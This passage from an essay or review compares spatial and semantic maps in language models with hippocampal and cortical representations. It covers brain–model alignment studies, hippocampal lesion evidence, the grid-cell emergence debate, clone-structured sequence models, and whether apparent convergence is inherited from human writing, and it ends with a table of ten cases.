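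Poor captions can't explain the whole gap between vision and language. Koepke and colleagues used much longer captions generated by Google's Gemini, and agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When they kept only the three leading components of each model, the correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.75. Adding the remaining components lowered it to 0.55. Slow waves dominate word vectors in a similar way, so different systems may agree best on the coarse patterns that are most prominent in the data.

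O'Keefe and Nadel defined a cognitive map by its distances and directions. So if two systems agree on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are, they share something closer to a graph than to a map.

### Language models and the cortex

Huh and colleagues cite the resemblance between networks and brains as further support. If they are right, whatever makes networks more alike should also make them more like brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states this prediction explicitly. The strongest recent case for this resemblance is *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, a review in *Neuron* by Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026).

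In most of the studies the review covers, people listen to a story or talk while electrodes or a scanner record their brains, and a language model processes the same words. Researchers fit a linear map from the model's activations to the brain activity, then test it on words they left out of the fitting. In one study with about 100 hours of natural conversation, activations from the speech model Whisper predicted brain activity far better than phonemes or parts of speech did. Its early, acoustic activations best predicted activity in areas for hearing and articulation, and its later, language activations best predicted activity in higher language areas. According to the review, larger language models also tend to match the brain better.

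Nastase and colleagues write that a good linear fit shows that the model and the brain both carry certain features of what the person hears. The fit does not by itself show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. They defend the narrower claim that both have converged on the same format, in which patterns are spread over many units and the distances and directions between those patterns encode meaning.

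That claim is plausible but rather easy to satisfy. According to the review, codes of this kind are nearly everywhere in the brain, and almost any large neural network has one. The linear fit's success on new words is more informative because it requires some agreement about which words are alike. But Gröger and colleagues point to work showing that fits with very many dimensions can inflate a model's apparent match to the brain, which makes comparisons between small and large models hard to trust.

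The timing of the match is also hard to interpret. A model's activations for a word predict brain activity before the word begins, perhaps because the listener anticipates it. Neighbouring words are related, though, so the activations could instead be predicting the brain's response to earlier words. The effect remains after researchers remove the preceding words' vectors, but Nastase and colleagues still describe its interpretation as an active debate.

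They also list large differences between people and language models. A person would need thousands of years to read the text used to train recent models. A transformer has exact access to thousands of earlier words, whereas a listener must compress speech as it arrives. Children also act on the world and on the people around them, while a model in training only receives text.

The review argues that language models don't work by applying rules to symbols. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, published the same month, describes models that bind names to abstract roles and compares them to a classical symbol-processing machine. Both accounts can be right if the symbols are approximate and consist of patterns in the same continuous space. While researchers disagree about which algorithm the transformer uses, it is too early to say that the brain uses the same one.

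### Language without a hippocampus

Most of the recordings in the review come from the cortex, and evidence from damage to the hippocampus suggests the cortex is the right place to look. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. He could form almost no new lasting memories of events, but he remained able to hold a conversation for the rest of his life.

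He had learned English before the operation, so his case doesn't show whether people need the hippocampus to acquire language. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampal damage dated from birth or childhood. They had severe trouble remembering daily events, yet they had attended ordinary schools and had language skills within or close to the normal range. So the hippocampus doesn't seem to be essential even for acquiring language, although all three had some hippocampal tissue left.

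Hippocampal damage does affect language in subtler ways. Jake Kurczek and colleagues found in 2013 that people with such damage had more difficulty working out whom a pronoun referred to. This suggests that the cortex may be the better comparison for how a model processes a sentence, and the hippocampus for how it retrieves a detail from twenty pages earlier. Molaison could understand a sentence, but he would have forgotten such a detail after a distraction.

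Seol takes the opposite view in *The Giant Hippocampus*. He argues that a transformer is a poor model of the cortex as a whole because it repeats one kind of block, while areas of the cortex differ in their layers and cells according to what they do. In his account, transformers are good at binding items together and predicting sequences, which are the functions of the hippocampal formation. He thinks they spread to images and sound because they suit graphics chips, and he proposes using them only as the memory component of a more varied system.

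The premise about the cortex is sound, but it doesn't support a conclusion about the hippocampus in particular. Prediction and binding aren't unique to that region, and the *Neuron* review describes prediction in cortical language areas at length. Seol also cites a study that provides a good argument against his own view. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old microprocessor whose wiring was already fully known. Removing certain transistors stopped *Donkey Kong* but not other games, which made those transistors seem specific to it. They actually performed general operations that the game happened to need. If such detailed evidence can mislead researchers about how a chip computes, a broad similarity in function can't show that a transformer computes as a hippocampus does.

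### Do networks rediscover grid cells?

Artificial networks trained to navigate test more directly whether brains and machines arrive at the same algorithm. Several groups trained recurrent networks on path integration and found units that resemble grid cells. If the task alone produces these units, grid cells may be the natural solution to path integration, and the brain presumably uses the same solution.

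Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in their 2022 paper "No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience". They trained large numbers of networks with different designs and settings. The networks usually learned to track position, but grid cells appeared only under particular choices, especially in how the researchers encoded the position the network had to report. They argued that the earlier results came more from these choices than from the task.

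Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory predicts grid cells when the target code favours a suitable wavelength and the network's activity can't go below zero, and no grid cells otherwise. On their reading, the many failures came from settings that didn't meet both conditions.

Both sides can be right about the networks. The reply defends the theory but concedes that path integration isn't enough. The remaining question is whether the brain meets the theory's conditions. Recordings suggest that two of the theory's central assumptions probably don't hold in the brain.

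In later work, whether grid cells emerged in navigation models still depended on training settings and network design. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, obtained grid-like units even in tasks with no spatial content, though in navigation tasks the units appeared only with suitable training settings. If such units appear without a spatial task, their presence is even weaker evidence of path integration. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) found place cells under nearly all its settings, but one design change cut the number of grid cells in one group of units from 58 to 3, and another eliminated them.

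Dorrell and Whittington are more sympathetic to path integration. They write in their review that the need for an efficient code can produce triangular lattices, and that adding path integration aligns them. But some early networks developed square lattices, and others, including TEM, had separate groups of grid cells only because researchers built them in. Nor has anyone reported finding in a trained network the mechanism used by the best-known hand-built models, where cells that respond to a combination of position and direction shift the pattern of activity as the animal moves. Rats have cells with such combined responses. A trained network could therefore have the right lattice but shift it by a different mechanism.

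### Predicting what comes next

Brains and language models both predict, which may be the most natural explanation for why both form maps. In 2024, Rajkumar Vasudeva Raju and colleagues argued that the hippocampus needs no built-in notion of space. In their account, it learns sequences of sensations, and a map emerges because a map is a compact way to predict them.

Their model extends one by George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, which addresses the problem that different places can look the same. Suppose one corridor shows a star, then a grey wall, then a door, and another shows a circle, then an identical grey wall, then a window. A model with a single state for "grey wall" can only give the door and the window a probability of 50% each.

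The clone-structured model gives every sensation several hidden states, called clones. Training adjusts the probabilities of moving between clones to make the observed sequences more likely. After training, one clone of the grey wall follows the star and leads to the door, while another follows the circle and leads to the window, so the model predicts correctly every time. In a room with a plain floor, the same process can separate spots that look alike, and the links between their clones come to match the room's layout.

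Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* by recording thousands of CA1 neurons in mice over many days. During that time, the mice learned two similar virtual tracks, on which an early cue indicated where the reward would be. At first, the parts of the tracks that looked alike produced similar activity. With training, the patterns separated until they were almost unrelated, or orthogonal. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, describes the result as having the properties of a state machine, a system that is always in one of a limited set of states.

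Sun and colleagues found that a clone-structured model reproduced both the final patterns and the stages by which the mice reached them, while several standard neural networks did not naturally do so. The final separation is partly built into the model, because its clones are separate states from the start. The matching order of learning is better evidence, since many systems can reach the same code by different routes.

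This result supports the idea that prediction gives rise to maps in both brains and transformers, but it counts against the idea that both use the same algorithm. The model that matched the mice is a kind of hidden Markov model, which keeps a current state and updates it with each sensation. A transformer has less need for such a state because it can access the whole preceding sequence.

Prediction isn't sufficient for a good map, either. The taxi models trained on efficient routes predicted legal turns almost perfectly but had poor maps, while the model trained on random walks had a good one. Othello networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. A learner keeps the distinctions its predictions require, so the claim should be that predicting *varied* sequences produces maps. Rats can generate such sequences by exploring, while language models depend on what people have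 written.

### Convergence or inheritance

Both maps could also arise from the statistics of the data, since Karkada and colleagues explain word vectors with mathematics that also appears in theories of grid cells. That mathematics would explain the brain only if the hippocampal formation learns in a similar way.

Convergence normally means that two systems reached the same point independently, as birds and bats both evolved flight. Language models aren't independent of human brains, because people wrote their training text. If people think of years as a line and of the recent past in more detail, their writing will reflect this, and a model that imitates the writing will learn the pattern. Huh and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI models, because researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware.

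Comparisons with rodents partly avoid the problem because the training data didn't come from rodents. A resemblance to place cells is therefore stronger evidence of convergence than a resemblance to human judgements, provided that nobody designed it in. TEM-t doesn't fully meet this condition because its designers had the hippocampus in mind. Claude's representation of character count does, but its resemblance to place cells is limited to overlapping fields along a line.

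The table sets the ten cases against the four claims.

| Case and its biological counterpart | Same information | Similar geometry | Same algorithm | Same cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Llama 2; place and grid cells | Only in part, since the model has no location of its own | No known place or grid fields | No sign of path integration | Possibly, if distance shapes both sets of statistics |
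| Dates; time cells and mental timelines | Dates match, but elapsed time does not | Both compress the remote past | No evidence yet of a movable viewpoint | Possibly inherited from human writing |
| Word statistics; grid cells | Position is readable from both | Both contain waves, but only grid cells form triangles | Word counts do not track movement | The best-supported case in theory |
| Othello board; an animal's sense of its surroundings | Both hold the current state of a small world | The board is fixed, but ownership depends on the player | Unlikely, since the network can reread every move | Both may keep what prediction needs |
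| Line position in Claude; place and boundary cells | Both encode position and distance to an edge | Both have overlapping fields | Unlikely, since Claude counts by looking back | Both must tell nearby positions apart |
| Routes and layouts; rats in mazes | Yes, after training on varied routes | Layouts appear, but not grid cells | The taxi model comes closest, with its running position | Prediction, if the routes vary enough |
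| Attention; the hippocampal index | Not a claim about content | Both may keep similar memories apart | Attention matches a memory model, not a proven brain circuit | Both must retrieve from partial cues |
| TEM-t; the hippocampal formation | Both encode places and what is there | Some units resemble grid and band cells | Very close to TEM, which is itself a hypothesis | Both benefit from reusing structure |
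| Concepts; hippocampal codes for meaning | Both carry meaning and hidden context | Both have reusable directions, but six-fold signals come only from brains | Unknown | Shared tasks, or inheritance through text |
| Family trees; linked memories | Both support unstated relations | Nobody has compared them directly | Matches one side of an unsettled debate | Both meet the same relations repeatedly |
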